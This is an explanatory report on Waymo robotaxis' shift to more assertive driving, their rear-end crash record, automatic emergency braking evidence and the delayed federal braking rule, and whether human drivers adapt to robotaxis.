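Waymo has moved some way toward more assertive driving. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes cars that used to wait politely at four-way stops and now push ahead. One San Francisco driver followed two Waymos that changed lanes at the same time in a tunnel. Another Waymo set off from a four-way stop at the same time as the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signaling.

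Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo could not have expanded in busy San Francisco without the change. Traffic rules can also conflict. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but shouldn't obstruct traffic either, so a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross the line to get around it, as a human would.

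Some of the people Bindley interviewed liked the change. A regular passenger who had avoided taking Waymos downtown now finds that they get around as well as an Uber driver. Others were uneasy. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, was still in a crosswalk but just clear of a Waymo's front when it accelerated. Police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo for making an illegal U-turn in front of them. One resident had heard of a Waymo rolling through a stop, though Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully.

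Assertive driving could make a robotaxi more or less likely to be hit from behind. A car that hesitates less surprises the driver behind less often, especially at turns. But if it also changes lanes quickly into small gaps, it ends up close in front of drivers who haven't had time to adjust.

Waymo's published totals, which allow only a rough check, show no sign that more assertive driving has made front-to-rear injury crashes more common. From January to June 2026, after Bindley's article, its cars had 31 such crashes, compared with about 67 expected from human drivers. That is 54% fewer, up from 44% fewer through the end of 2025. The 2026 figures are differences between two cumulative totals, so any revision to the earlier figures would change them. The improvement is also small enough to be chance, the totals include crashes in which the Waymo hit the car ahead, and the company hasn't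 said when each change in driving style reached its cars.

There is little evidence that the new driving style caused Waymo's other troubles in 2026. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarizes a CNN investigation that found hundreds of alleged incidents, including failures to yield to pedestrians and close calls with cyclists and schoolchildren. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Assertive driving could have caused some of them, but Maxwell doesn't make that connection. In November 2026, California regulators banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway driving nationwide, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The recall that followed concerned closed freeway lanes and intersections where police direct traffic. While it lasts, the suspension also keeps Waymos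 off the roads where an unexpected stop would be most dangerous.

### Automatic brakes on the car behind

Automatic emergency braking, or AEB, brakes a car when its sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver hasn't reacted enough. On the following car, it works even if the driver is looking at a phone or doesn't expect the robotaxi to stop. It could therefore prevent some of these crashes even if their cause remains unsettled.

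The largest study of AEB linked manufacturers' records on 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states. It found that AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 49%, according to Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes*. The systems are also improving. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023, as reported in MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*. (MITRE is a nonprofit research organization.)

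In 49 recent serious crashes, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Suppose half of the vehicles on those streets already have AEB, a share invented for illustration, and that it halves their rear-end crashes. Adding AEB to the other half would then cut the 49 crashes to about 33. Eliminating all surprising braking would cut them only to 46, by the lower estimate in an earlier section.

The 49% is an average for all rear-end crashes, and nobody has measured the effect of AEB in vehicles following robotaxis. The effect may be smaller in the worst crashes, where the driver behind is often speeding. AEB would also prevent some rear-end crashes into human-driven cars, so the robotaxi and human crash rates might both fall without the ratio between them changing. AEB does little for motorcyclists, since few motorcycles have it.

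#### The delayed federal rule

Nearly all new American cars already have automatic emergency braking (AEB) because of a voluntary pledge that 20 manufacturers made in 2016. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which helped broker the pledge, reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that they have now met its last target, which covered heavier pickups and vans. The pledge's standard is low, and many current systems do much better. A system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both.

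A federal rule issued in 2024 would require cars to avoid hitting other vehicles at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Lawsuits and a regulatory freeze then left manufacturers unsure when the rule would take effect and in what form, as Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its reason is that 2025 models still have difficulty avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light. The proposal is open for public comment for 60 days after publication, so the delay is not final, although the headline of NHTSA's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes it sound that way.

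In its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety organizations and insurers, calls the extension unnecessary because the industry already had more than five years to comply. The group also finds it odd that the government is delaying automatic braking in ordinary cars while speeding up approval of self-driving cars that depend on it.

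The delay probably matters less for robotaxis in city traffic than for highway safety. Many of the vehicles that hit robotaxis are going slowly enough for existing automatic emergency braking (AEB) to help, and the bigger limit is how long older cars without AEB stay on the road.

NHTSA is also asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. A stricter standard could make millions of ordinary cars brake for things that aren't there, so the regulator faces much the same trade-off as a robotaxi developer.

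### Will drivers get used to robotaxis?

Drivers who meet robotaxis every day could learn where the cars tend to stop, and leave more room. They could also learn that robotaxis nearly always give way, and take advantage of it. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Adam Millard-Ball, which used game theory to argue that if a self-driving car always yields, other people's best strategy is to go first. Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether self-driving cars should vary their behavior a little to discourage this. Less predictable cars would deter some people from cutting in, but would also be harder to follow safely.

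The evidence so far doesn't show which kind of learning will have the larger effect. None of the studies of headways and cut-ins follows the same drivers from their first week with robotaxis to their hundredth. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, stable differences between drivers outweighed the effect of more automated trucks. If city traffic is similar, habitual tailgaters will mostly keep tailgating, whatever they learn about robotaxis. Phoenix, where people have had the longest to adapt, is also where driverless Waymos were hit from behind in more injury crashes than the human benchmark predicted.

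Software updates make it harder for people to adapt to robotaxis. Schreiber told Bindley that the Waymo at the crosswalk caught him off guard, and he guessed, correctly, that the company had made its cars more aggressive. A driver who has spent a year learning where Waymos hesitate could likewise be surprised when an update changes where they stop. Companies could reduce this problem by announcing changes to how their cars brake and introducing them gradually.
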